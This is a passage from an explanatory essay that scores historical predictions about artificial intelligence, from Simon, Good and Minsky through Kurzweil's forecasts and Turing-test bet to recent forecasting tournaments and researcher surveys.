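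The last prediction, the only one about theories of people, was that within ten years most theories in psychology would be computer programs or "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". Conversable Economist leaves out the last six words. In the shortened version, any theory made up of qualitative statements would count, so the prediction might already have been true in 1957.

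Judged by its full wording, the forecast clearly failed. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* examines the records of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, where one might have expected the idea of the mind as a computer to catch on. The center had a computer but by 1969 had still run no simulations of thinking. In 1965–66 the machine was in use for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Psychologists took up the idea only once they had personal computers in the late 1970s. Even then, many wrote their theories in ordinary prose, and nobody seems to have counted whether the rest ever made up a majority.

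In the same speech, Simon said there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". The mathematician Richard Bellman called it irresponsible to use such words without defining them. Simon and Newell replied that they meant the words exactly as they apply to people. So Simon thought a machine that could do the task was very close to having a mind.

### "Any work that a man can do"

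Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* dates it to 1965. *The Logic Theorist and its children* dates it to the late 1960s and gives a deadline of 1985. Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. Simon repeated it in a 1965 book, which is probably where the later date comes from.

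Simon used the economic principle of comparative advantage to predict which jobs people would have in twenty years. A lawyer who types twice as fast as her assistant should still leave the typing to him, because her time is worth more in court. In the same way, Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment and providing face-to-face services.

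Muehlhauser concludes that it isn't clear whether Simon was predicting anything like human-level AI. That may be too generous, because comparative advantage explains why people would still have jobs even if machines could do everything, just as a lawyer who can type may still hire a typist. Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do was false in 1980 and is still false. But people did go on driving bulldozers, and Simon hadn't predicted mass unemployment, although readers who see only the isolated quotation might think he had.

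### Good's receding dates

Good made at least four forecasts in eleven years, all of which Muehlhauser quotes.

| Year | What Good expected | Date he gave | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ (1972 to 1989) | 20 |
| 1962 | Machines that design better machines and transform science | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | By the end of the century | up to 35 |
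| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take 10 years | 24 |

He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The 1959 brain may have been more modest, although he expected it to design an even better one. If the first and last forecasts are about roughly the same thing, the central date moved from 1979 to 1994 in 11 years, so the expected wait grew by four years.

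Good was more careful than Simon in that he usually gave a range or said how confident he was, but his ranges were still too narrow. His 1970 range ended in 2004, when no computer could hold a sensible conversation, let alone surpass the cleverest person.

### Minsky and *Life* magazine

In 1961 Minsky said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". He lived until 2016, but the forecast can't be wrong because he said only "may". He went further in 1967, writing that within a generation machines would be able to do nearly everything that takes intellect and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 20 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1987 and 1997. By 1997 a computer could beat Kasparov at chess, but computers still couldn't reliably recognise a cat in a photograph, so the forecast failed. Chen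 and his co-authors might say that it has since come true, while Marcus would disagree.

A far more extreme forecast appeared in *Life* in November 1970. The journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal.

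There are good reasons to believe him. In his article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford, Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also claimed that Shakey could work on the Moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that the robot's team had never demonstrated anything for Darrach and that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context.

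It's harder to say what Minsky did believe in 1970. He later recalled agreeing with McCarthy that it would take "four to four hundred years", but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky saying this is from 1981, and he found no copy of the rebuttal. Minsky shouldn't be judged on the quotation, or given much credit for the caution he remembered. McCarthy's range is also so wide that almost any evidence would be consistent with it.

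### Why chess seemed to be enough

Chess was a sensible place to start because its rules are exact and it's easy to tell who won, but many early researchers expected much more from it. They believed that whoever understood great chess would have reached "the core of human intellectual behavior", according to an account by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck that Muehlhauser quotes. The idea had a long history. The chapter on Allen Newell in *This Could Be Important* describes a belief, going back at least to Aristotle, that reasoning was "the glory of human intelligence".

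The argument was roughly that people need to think deeply to play great chess, so a machine that does so must think deeply too. The premise is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a machine might play in another way. Feigenbaum and McCorduck point out that even the human evidence was poor, since some brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and many brilliant people play mediocre chess.

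Hofstadter made the assumption explicit in 1979, when he guessed that no program that could only play chess would be able to beat everyone at it. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He also guessed that no program would write beautiful music until it had emotions as complex as ours.

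Deep Blue could only play chess. For each possible move, it worked out Kasparov's best reply, its own best answer, and so on, usually for about six moves by each side. It scored each resulting position on some 8,000 features, such as how well pawns shielded the king, and chose the move that led to the best score it could force.

There are about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so six moves by each side can go in

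> 35¹² ≈ 3 × 10¹⁸

different ways. Deep Blue examined an average of about 126 million positions a second, and at that speed it would have needed more than 800 years to look at them all. It could skip most of them, though. If a bishop move lets Kasparov take the queen for nothing, there's no point in studying his other 34 replies. When a program happens to look at the best moves first, this trick reduces the work to about 2 × 35⁶ positions, or 3.7 billion, which Deep Blue could get through in half a minute. In practice the order is never perfect, and it spent some of its time following forcing lines much deeper.

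Deep Blue also had a library of openings that grandmasters had helped prepare. In the sixth and last game, it sacrificed a knight on the eighth move, and Kasparov resigned 11 moves later. The sacrifice came from the library, though it looked like sudden insight.

Hofstadter accepted that he'd been wrong about chess. After Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in 1996, he told the *New York Times* that a player could bypass deep thinking, "the way you can fly without flapping your wings".

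This kind of response is an example of the AI effect, and people who build AI systems often complain about it. Hofstadter had quoted a version of the complaint in 1979, crediting the computer scientist Larry Tesler with saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. The complaint is fair when someone drops a test merely because a machine has passed it. If every solved task stops counting, the claim that machines aren't intelligent can never be proven wrong, just like a forecast without a deadline.

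But Hofstadter had a better reason. He had thought chess was a sign of general intelligence, and then Deep Blue won by a method that was useless for anything else. This was easy to check, since Deep Blue could not play checkers. The same argument is much weaker against a system that passes many unrelated tests, because such a system would need a separate shortcut for each.

### Moravec's paradox

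Deep Blue couldn't move its own pieces, so one of its programmers sat opposite Kasparov and moved them by hand, a job any child could have done.

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern in 1988. It's comparatively easy to make a computer do well at checkers or on an intelligence test, and very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. He attributed this to evolution. Our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to get good at seeing and moving, so we do both without noticing the work involved. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and we find it hard because we're not very good at it, which doesn't mean it takes a lot of computation.

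If Moravec was right, the early researchers had nearly reversed the order of difficulty. They expected to solve the impressive problems first and assumed that the rest would be easy. Some had seen part of the problem. Shannon remarked in 1961 that long calculations were easy for computers and pattern recognition was unusually difficult. Many of the jobs that Simon thought people would keep involved rough ground and flexible movement.

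Good came closest to anticipating Moravec's point. In 1962 he argued that the main problem was to build a machine with "the latent intelligence of a small lizard", which can't play draughts at all. He thought a machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times more than that, and one with Newton's only slightly more than the baby. He had the order of difficulty about right but still gave 1978 as the date, so seeing the point wasn't enough to make his forecast accurate.

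Moravec's paradox fits the evidence less well now than it did in 1988, because computers have learned from huge numbers of examples to recognise faces and transcribe speech very well. The paradox still fits movement better than it fits perception. By late 2026 AI systems had apparently settled a 90-year-old question in mathematics, but Astra had no published result on the Coffee Test.

### What Dreyfus got right and wrong

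The best-known critic of the early optimism was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In 1965 he wrote a blunt critique, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, for the RAND Corporation, a research institute where Newell and Simon had done much of their work.

Dreyfus noticed a cycle in AI research in which an early success led to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He predicted that the optimism of 1965 would follow the same cycle, and within about ten years it had. He argued that people understand an ambiguous sentence from its context and recognise objects through processes they aren't aware of, and that a program following explicit rules could do neither. He doubted that researchers could fix this by adding more rules.

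For example, a person can easily tell that "it" means the trophy in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". If you change "big" to "small", "it" means the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a program needs some information about trophies and suitcases to tell which one "it" means, and there is no obvious end to the rules it would need for everything else people talk about.

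Armstrong and colleagues call this astoundingly prescient but think Dreyfus pushed it too far. He suggested that computers might be close to their limit and that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines. He thought researchers would eventually have to consider machines that weren't digital. Language models, which run on digital computers, now handle the trophy sentence easily.

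Muehlhauser, who also found the paper impressive, reads it more kindly, saying that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of the time. Armstrong and colleagues argue that the 1965 text strongly suggests a limit to AI progress, whatever Dreyfus said afterwards. On either reading, Dreyfus was right about hand-written rules but gave little hint that a digital computer might learn to do without them. Shannon came closer to that idea in 1961, when he imagined a computer in which no single part had an easily described job and groups of parts worked together. This fairly describes a neural network, though Shannon thought it might need a new type of machine.

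Dreyfus gave no dates, so we can't score his predictions as we can Simon's. His critics were delighted when he lost a chess game to the program Mac Hack in 1967, but the loss had no bearing on his argument. His 1965 report had said that programs did not yet play even amateur chess, and by 1967 one did.

At the time, an outsider would have had trouble deciding whom to believe. The Dartmouth organisers had relevant expertise that Dreyfus lacked. Muehlhauser guesses that he might have shared Simon and Minsky's optimism after a few hours with them, but that a week of serious study would probably have brought him closer to the sceptics. One sceptic, John Pierce, the research director at Bell Labs, said he was no expert on computers. He asked "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" when Minsky offered in 1961 to bet on what machines would eventually do.

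### What 67 computer scientists expected in 1972

Famous quotations are a poor guide to what most researchers thought, because those who expected nothing dramatic had little reason to write forecasts. The earliest known survey is from 1972. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported estimates from 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence of when there would be computing systems with "intelligence at [the] adult human level".

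| Answer | Period it refers to | Share |
|---|---|---:|
| Within 20 years | By 1992 | 27% |
| In 20 to 50 years | 1992 to 2022 | 32% |
| In more than 50 years | After 2022 | 42% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. If the answers in the middle group were spread evenly, the median was about 2014, well after the dates Minsky and Good gave. Nearly three-quarters of these scientists thought it would take more than 20 years.

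The survey doesn't show that researchers had always been so cautious. Some of the 67 had probably changed their minds by 1972, because Simon's ten years had run out and machine translation had lost its American government funding. They also weren't asked how sure they were, so a person who answered "20 to 50 years" may have been nearly certain or just picking the middle option.

The 27% were wrong. Most of the 32% probably were too, unless they would have accepted the first version of ChatGPT, released in the last weeks of 2022. If Chen and his co-authors are right that language models now have general intelligence, many of the remaining 42% were right, though some may have had a much later century in mind.

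## What collections of past predictions show

People still quote Simon's and Good's forecasts partly because they were bold, so the errors in them may not be typical. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to judge AI forecasters as a group, using 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012. Two researchers had collected these for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Of the 257, 95 gave a date for AI that could match people. Two years later, Armstrong and colleagues applied the same method to several famous predictions.

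### Turning a claim into something testable

One method counts any statement about future AI as a prediction if it could turn out to be false, and sorts these predictions into four types.

| Type | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Within a decade of 2011, AI systems will be replacing scientists | The decade ends and they aren't |
| Scenario | If a human-level AI is cheap to run and easy to copy, it will cause mass unemployment | Such an AI exists and most people keep their jobs |
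| Plan | Scanning a human brain and simulating the scan will produce an AI | Somebody does it and gets no AI |
| General claim about the field | Nobody can build an AI without a new understanding of knowledge | Somebody builds one without it |

Only a timeline fails just because time passes. A scenario or a plan can wait for ever if nobody meets its condition.

Many claims need rewriting before anyone can test them. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a machine can't equal a human mind, because any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic contains a true statement it cannot prove. His argument sets no limit on what a machine can do in practice, so no experiment could refute it. Armstrong and his co-authors replaced it with a weaker claim, that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI. They warn against choosing a version because it is easy to mock or easy to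 defend, and accept that a claim's original author may disagree with the new version.

### Three predictions from Searle

Searle's Chinese room looks like a hopeless case, because the argument allows a computer to behave exactly like a person and denies only that it understands. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless drew three predictions from his 1980 paper and the intuitions behind it:

1. Philosophical progress on the gap between handling symbols and understanding them may help people design better AI.
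2. Researchers who credit simple symbol-handling programs with understanding are mistaken, and their approach won't succeed.
3. Other things being equal, a project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that only copies what the mind does.

In 2014 they judged the first two predictions correct. They were right about the second. SHRDLU, a program from around 1970, responded sensibly to "pick up a big red block", but "red" was only a label to it, and it couldn't handle the idea of red outside its small world of blocks. Researchers largely abandoned this approach from the 1980s onwards. The verdict on the first prediction is too generous, because the only evidence for that prediction is the same change of approach, which doesn't show that philosophy had helped.

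They called the third prediction too early to judge. It depends on the added assumption that faking understanding is harder than showing real understanding. Suppose two equally good teams try to build a machine that passes the Turing test, one by programming ordinary computers and the other by using brain tissue or something like it. If Searle is right, only the second team's machine might understand anything, so that team should have the easier job.

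GPT-4.5 has since passed one version of the Turing test on ordinary digital chips. This favours the first team, though nobody seems to have put comparable money and talent into a chatbot made of living neurons. It's also unclear which team a neural network belongs to, because its design is loosely based on the brain but Searle would have called it just another program. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala also worded the prediction differently, saying that the project based on brains was more likely to produce something that *seemed conscious*, which isn't the same as passing a Turing test.

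We still can't mark the third prediction right or wrong. But the assumption behind it now looks weaker, at least to anyone who agrees with Searle that language models understand nothing, because on that view GPT-4.5 can seem more human than real people in a five-minute conversation without understanding anything.

### Why experts do badly at dating AI

Someone who predicts human-level AI in 30 years may have retired before the prediction can be checked, and won't get a second attempt, whereas a weather forecaster can check a forecast the next day and try again.

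Armstrong and Sotala compared AI forecasting with the conditions under which, according to psychological research, experts tend to judge well. Experts do better when they get quick feedback, repeat the same task, can break the problem into parts, can check their answer objectively, and work where everybody expects some errors. People who predict when AI will arrive clearly have only the last of these advantages.

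Experts can still improve their predictions by breaking the problem into parts or building an explicit model. Studies in other fields have found that a simple model designed by experts often predicts better than the experts themselves.

Many AI forecasters used a model, usually based on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They estimated the computing power of the brain and worked out when a computer would match it. But they often didn't show that enough computing power is all that AI needs. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", progress that comes from hard work and money, from "insight", which takes new ideas. Project managers can predict grind fairly well, but nobody has a good way to predict insight. In 2012, for example, no mathematician could have given a reliable date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

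### Ninety-five dates

To compare the 95 dated forecasts, Armstrong reduced each to a single year, either the midpoint of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance. Some cases required judgement. In 1965, for example, Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive within the twentieth century. His forecast becomes 2000 (35 years ahead) if treated as a deadline, or 1982 (17 years ahead) if treated as the midpoint of a range from 1965 to 2000.

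The choice matters because the main finding was about how many years ahead the forecasts placed AI. Over a third placed it 15 to 25 years ahead. The predicted dates otherwise varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years when dates beyond 2100 were excluded, and gaps of 50 years between forecasts were common.

Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the forecasts, and only 12 of those predicted AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. This gives little support to the popular explanation that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Another explanation is that people choose 15 to 25 years because it is close enough to make their work sound relevant but too far off to embarrass them during their career. The peak in the data fits this explanation, but it isn't enough to establish anyone's motives.

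They also reported that experts did no better than non-experts, but this result comes from a spreadsheet mistake. In the reported figures, 21 of 62 expert forecasts (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert forecasts (39%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 2014 paper gives nearly equal standard deviations, 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecaster arrived at the date. In that column, 62 forecasts were labelled "expert authority", which seems to mean that they rested on an expert's opinion without further argument. Good, Kurzweil and Hans Moravec each had some forecasts with this label and some without, depending on whether they had given reasons for the forecast. Brad Darrach,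 the journalist who wrote the unreliable *Life* article, had the label, but Marcus Hutter did not.

Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was an error. The later paper's figures of 26 and 27 years probably depend on the same column, so they aren't evidence about experts either. Instead of using that column, Armstrong sorted the forecasters by what they did.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
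|---|---:|---:|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| **All** | **36%** | **22%** |

The numbers are small, but the groups no longer look alike. AGI researchers chose 10 to 25 years twice as often as other AI researchers. This doesn't show who was more accurate, and the difference may arise partly because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it.

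### Why expired forecasts look short

Armstrong and Sotala also looked at the 15 forecasts that had already failed. These had put AI about as many years away as the full collection did, so the two authors suspected that recent forecasters were repeating earlier mistakes.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* rejects this reasoning because of selection bias. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30, and that no AI has arrived by the end of 2010. The table shows the arrival dates they predicted.

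| Year of forecast | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead | 30 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1990, expired | 2000, expired | 2010, expired |
| 1990 | 2000, expired | 2010, expired | 2020, open |
| 2000 | 2010, expired | 2020, open | 2030, open |

Six of the nine forecasts have expired: all three 10-year forecasts, two of the 20-year forecasts and one of the 30-year forecasts. The expired forecasts looked 16.7 years ahead on average, and the three open ones 26.7 years. The averages differ because more of the shorter forecasts have had time to expire. No generation of forecasters differed from the one before, so the gap does not show that forecasters became more patient.

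So if forecasters never changed, the failed forecasts should be shorter on average than the full collection. In Armstrong and Sotala's data they weren't. To get that result in the example, nine more people would have to make forecasts in 2010, with six saying 10 years, three saying 20 and nobody saying 30. The full collection would then have nine 10s, six 20s and three 30s, the same proportions as the failed forecasts. But the 2010 forecasters would expect AI much sooner than earlier ones did, in 13.3 years on average instead of 20. The resemblance that Armstrong and Sotala found therefore suggests, if anything, that early and late forecasters differed, though with only 15 failures it may mean nothing.

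The bias would disappear if the generations of forecasters were 100 years apart, because the date given in every forecast would pass before the next generation made its own. In the MIRI data, the typical forecast was for around 20 years ahead, and the typical gap between forecasts was also around 20 years.

It's safer to compare early and late forecasts directly, whether or not they have expired. AI Impacts found that forecasts made before 2000 were very similar to those made after. But all six from before 1980 gave a shorter time than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of being shorter, the chance of all six doing so would be (1/2)⁶, or less than 2%. The earliest public forecasters seem to have been unusually optimistic, although the computer scientists surveyed in 1972 were not.

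If later forecasters kept giving similar distances as the decades went by, they may have been ignoring what had happened in the meantime. AI Impacts accepts this as some evidence against them, but not as much as it seems. Suppose Maria thinks AI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after 23 years is

> 0.97²³ ≈ 0.50

so her median forecast is 23 years. If ten years pass without AI and she sees no reason to change the 3%, her median is still 23 years away. She has moved her date by a decade without contradicting herself. Whether she should have changed the 3% depends on what happened in AI research during those ten years.

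### Who gets into a collection

A direct comparison doesn't help if the collection is lopsided. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 individual forecasts in an edited version of the MIRI data and found that about 70% came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists. Eighteen came from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and many of its members discussed the future of technology on the same mailing lists. Twenty-three came from interviews that Alexander Kruel held in 2011 and 2012.

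Those groups add up to 46 of the 65 forecasts, or 71%. Muehlhauser also lists 29 "other" forecasts, which would make the total 75, so the 29 is probably a mistake for 19.

Kruel interviewed a varied group, including a historian and a Fields Medal-winning mathematician. But he published most of the interviews on a website that MIRI had created, and one of MIRI's founders belonged to the futurist circle. The collectors may have gathered the predictions that were easiest for them to find. Muehlhauser suggests that they might have gathered a rather different set if they had known more people in machine learning.

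The collection also has large gaps in time. It contains only three individual forecasts from between 1971 and 1992, too few to show what the field as a whole expected over those two decades. Two are by Moravec and one is by the AI researcher David Waltz, and all three are based on trends in computing power.

A list made up only of failures has a worse problem, because it can't show how often forecasters were right. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, labels each forecast either "falsified" or "open". It has no label for forecasts that came true, so it would look just as bad for forecasters who were right nine times out of ten. It also includes the "three to eight years" that Minsky denied saying.

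AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) allows for successes as well as failures. As of August 2026, it had settled five of its 12 forecasts, and one of the five had come true. But it selects the "loudest" public predictions and leaves unsettled ones out of its success rate. All five settled forecasts were about 2025 or earlier, so the 20% success rate is weak evidence about less prominent forecasts or those with later dates.

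### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

One way to avoid this bias is to check everything one person predicted for a given year once that year is over. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who had worked on speech and text recognition, made this possible in 1999 with *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which includes long lists of predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099.

Armstrong and colleagues split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and had them judged by nine volunteers, who made 531 assessments in total. Each volunteer judged the statements in random order, so that those who stopped early didn't all judge the same ones. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011. Kurzweil scored lower in a less careful exercise on another website, which didn't randomize the order.

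A later group of volunteers judged his predictions for 2019, with the results that Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports.

| Verdict | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---:|---:|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Could not decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

Assessors rated Kurzweil's predictions true or weakly true in 42% of assessments for 2009, but in only 24% for 2019. The 2019 predictions were harder because he made them 20 years ahead instead of ten. He also did badly on virtual reality, expecting ordinary phone calls in 2019 to include three-dimensional images so good that they could make someone seem physically present. Some of his predictions will no doubt come true later, but he made them for a specific year.

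Armstrong and colleagues call the 42% impressive because many of the predictions were quite specific. It's hard to know how impressive it is, since nobody graded another set of 1999 predictions in the same way. A cautious person could score far higher by predicting things that were nearly certain, such as that people would still drive cars.

Kurzweil gave himself much better marks for 2009. One review he commissioned counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct (94%), and another counted 127 of 147 (86%). The totals differ partly because people don't agree on where one prediction ends and the next begins. For example, he wrote that people would be harvesting unused computing power on the internet, creating virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of the human brain. Volunteers were already donating spare computing time to science projects in 1999, so the first half was fairly safe.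 If the second half fails, he can still get a point for the first, but only from an assessor who treats the sentence as two predictions.

A commenter quoted in *Assessing Kurzweil the results* adds that people interpret plain statements differently. If Kurzweil writes that students use a device, he might mean all students, most of them or a few, so a generous reader can count many failed predictions as successes. Still, differences of interpretation would have to be enormous to explain a gap between 42% and 86% or more. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that Kurzweil doesn't learn well from feedback.

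"The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions" rates Kurzweil's model as more reliable than his judgement, but accepts only part of the model. Kurzweil claimed that one law of acceleration governs the evolution of life, the history of technology and the growth of computing power. The paper tests such a law by asking whether it would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. A large meteor could have delayed complex life by millions of years, and a worse plague could have set back European technology by centuries, so a law that fixes those dates is hard to believe. Moore's law passes this test much more easily, because it's difficult to think of a single event that would have stopped computers from improving as long as a technological civilisation kept going.

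### The bet on 2029

Kurzweil's best-specified forecast is his bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. His opponent, the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, predicted in 2002 that none would. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), the stake is $20,000, which will go to a charity the winner chooses.

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules, which are far stricter than those of any test described so far. A committee picks three judges and three human competitors. Each judge exchanges typed messages with the computer and all three people for two hours each, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. The competitors may invent their life stories, so a computer can play a character.

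The computer has to pass in two ways. First, at least two of the three judges must decide that it is human. Second, each judge ranks the four competitors from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or beat the median of at least two of the people. Here is an invented result:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Median |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Computer | 3 | 2 | 4 | **3** |
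| Ann | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Carla | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The computer beats Ben and Carla, so it passes the ranking. Without the ranking, a computer could win just because two trusting judges thought everyone was human.

The rules also ban biological neurons, although a computer may simulate them. The team with the brain tissue in Searle's third prediction couldn't enter.

Jones and Bergen's results don't settle the bet. Their longest games lasted 15 minutes, while the bet's judges would have two hours with each competitor, and the committee can choose judges who know how language models tend to fail. When Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a Ukrainian boy, made headlines in 2014, Kurzweil tried it, found it lacking and didn't claim the money. He expected many doubtful claims of a pass before a convincing one.

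Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting website Metaculus whether a computer would pass the Turing test under the bet's rules before 2030 (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*). They gave it an 85% chance.

If Kurzweil wins his bet on the Turing test, he may have predicted the date correctly but not the method. He expected researchers to work out how the brain functions and copy it in software. The language models that now do best in Turing tests learned mainly from text that people had written.

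Kurzweil has also begun to attach the same year to a vaguer milestone, AGI. The Korean journalist 이 (2026), in *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려*, reports that Kurzweil said at a conference in San Francisco in April 2026 that AGI would certainly arrive by 2029 at the latest. The bet has three judges and a scoring rule, whereas the definition of AGI, he admitted, can be unclear.

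## Forecasts of near-term milestones scored since 2016

Kurzweil and Kapor may have to wait until 2029 to settle their bet. Researchers and hobby forecasters have also made many shorter-range predictions about AI, often with a probability and a date, and enough have now passed their deadlines to be scored.

### Gold at the mathematical olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school pupils have nine hours to solve six very hard problems. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people who have repeatedly beaten their peers in forecasting tournaments, when an AI would win gold there. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that superforecasters are about 1.5% of a self-selected group.

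In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems. The superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The Brier scores, the squared gaps between forecast and outcome, come out like this:

| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Score, since AI won gold | Score if it hadn't |
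|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95 | 0.0005 |
| Experts | 8.6% | (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84 | 0.007 |
| Someone who shrugs and says 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Lower Brier scores are better, so both groups did far worse than someone who gave even odds. The experts scored only slightly better than the superforecasters, although they thought gold was nearly four times as likely, because Brier scores differ little between small probabilities.

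It does reward people for giving the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 30% chance. If she says 30%, she can expect a score of

> 0.3 × (0.3 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.3 − 0)² = 0.21

If she says 0% to sound decisive, her expected score is 0.30, and if she says 50% to be safe, it is 0.25. No other answer has a better expected score than 30%.

Something with a 2.3% chance should still happen about once in 43 times, and this might have been one of those times. To find out, we need to look at the superforecasters' other forecasts.

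### The 2022 tournament

The olympiad question came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts from June to October 2022 about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Hadshar and the Institute count 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but those numbers are probably swapped, because 88 superforecasters answered one of the questions.

The forecasters went through four stages, working in teams and revising their answers as they argued. They could win prizes for accuracy and for explaining their reasoning well. The organisers couldn't wait until after 2030 to score forecasts for later dates, so for those they rewarded people for correctly predicting what the other participants would say. This method also rewards anyone who knows the conventional view.

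By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Three concerned AI benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about passages several thousand words long). The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
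| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The mistaken olympiad forecast was therefore not just bad luck. The four mistakes are not independent, though, because better language models probably explain all four results, and anyone who underestimated those models in 2022 would have got all four wrong.

The experts look more accurate than the superforecasters on the AI questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The climate questions help explain this. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also expected far too much carbon capture, and the experts expected nearly twice as much as the superforecasters. The experts expected technology to move faster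 on these questions, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

In both groups, individual forecasters did not beat two very simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

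Accuracy on these questions was also almost uncorrelated with people's views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so the scores are of very little help in deciding which group to believe about the distant future.

### Thirty-two milestones from 2016

Katja Grace ran a survey in 2016 that is now old enough to score. She got answers from 352 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They estimated when each of 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible.

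Levermore (2023) scored the median answers in February of that year. He judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, against about nine that the researchers had expected by then. Their Brier score was 0.21. He also worked out what they would have scored with different dates:

| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---:|
| As the researchers gave them | 0.21 |
| Every milestone 1.5 times further away | 0.27 |
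| Every milestone 1.5 times closer | 0.29 |
| The same dates, shuffled among the milestones | 0.31 |

Levermore concludes that the researchers did fairly well. That seems right about the overall pace, but 0.21 is less impressive than it looks. Someone who knew nothing about AI and gave every milestone a 25% chance would have scored

> (10 × 0.75² + 22 × 0.25²) ÷ 32 ≈ 0.22

Levermore's method made the researchers' forecasts look less accurate than they were. If researchers gave a task a 10% chance of being achieved within three years and a 50% chance within seven, he counted their forecast for five and a half years as 10%, when they presumably meant something nearer 35%.

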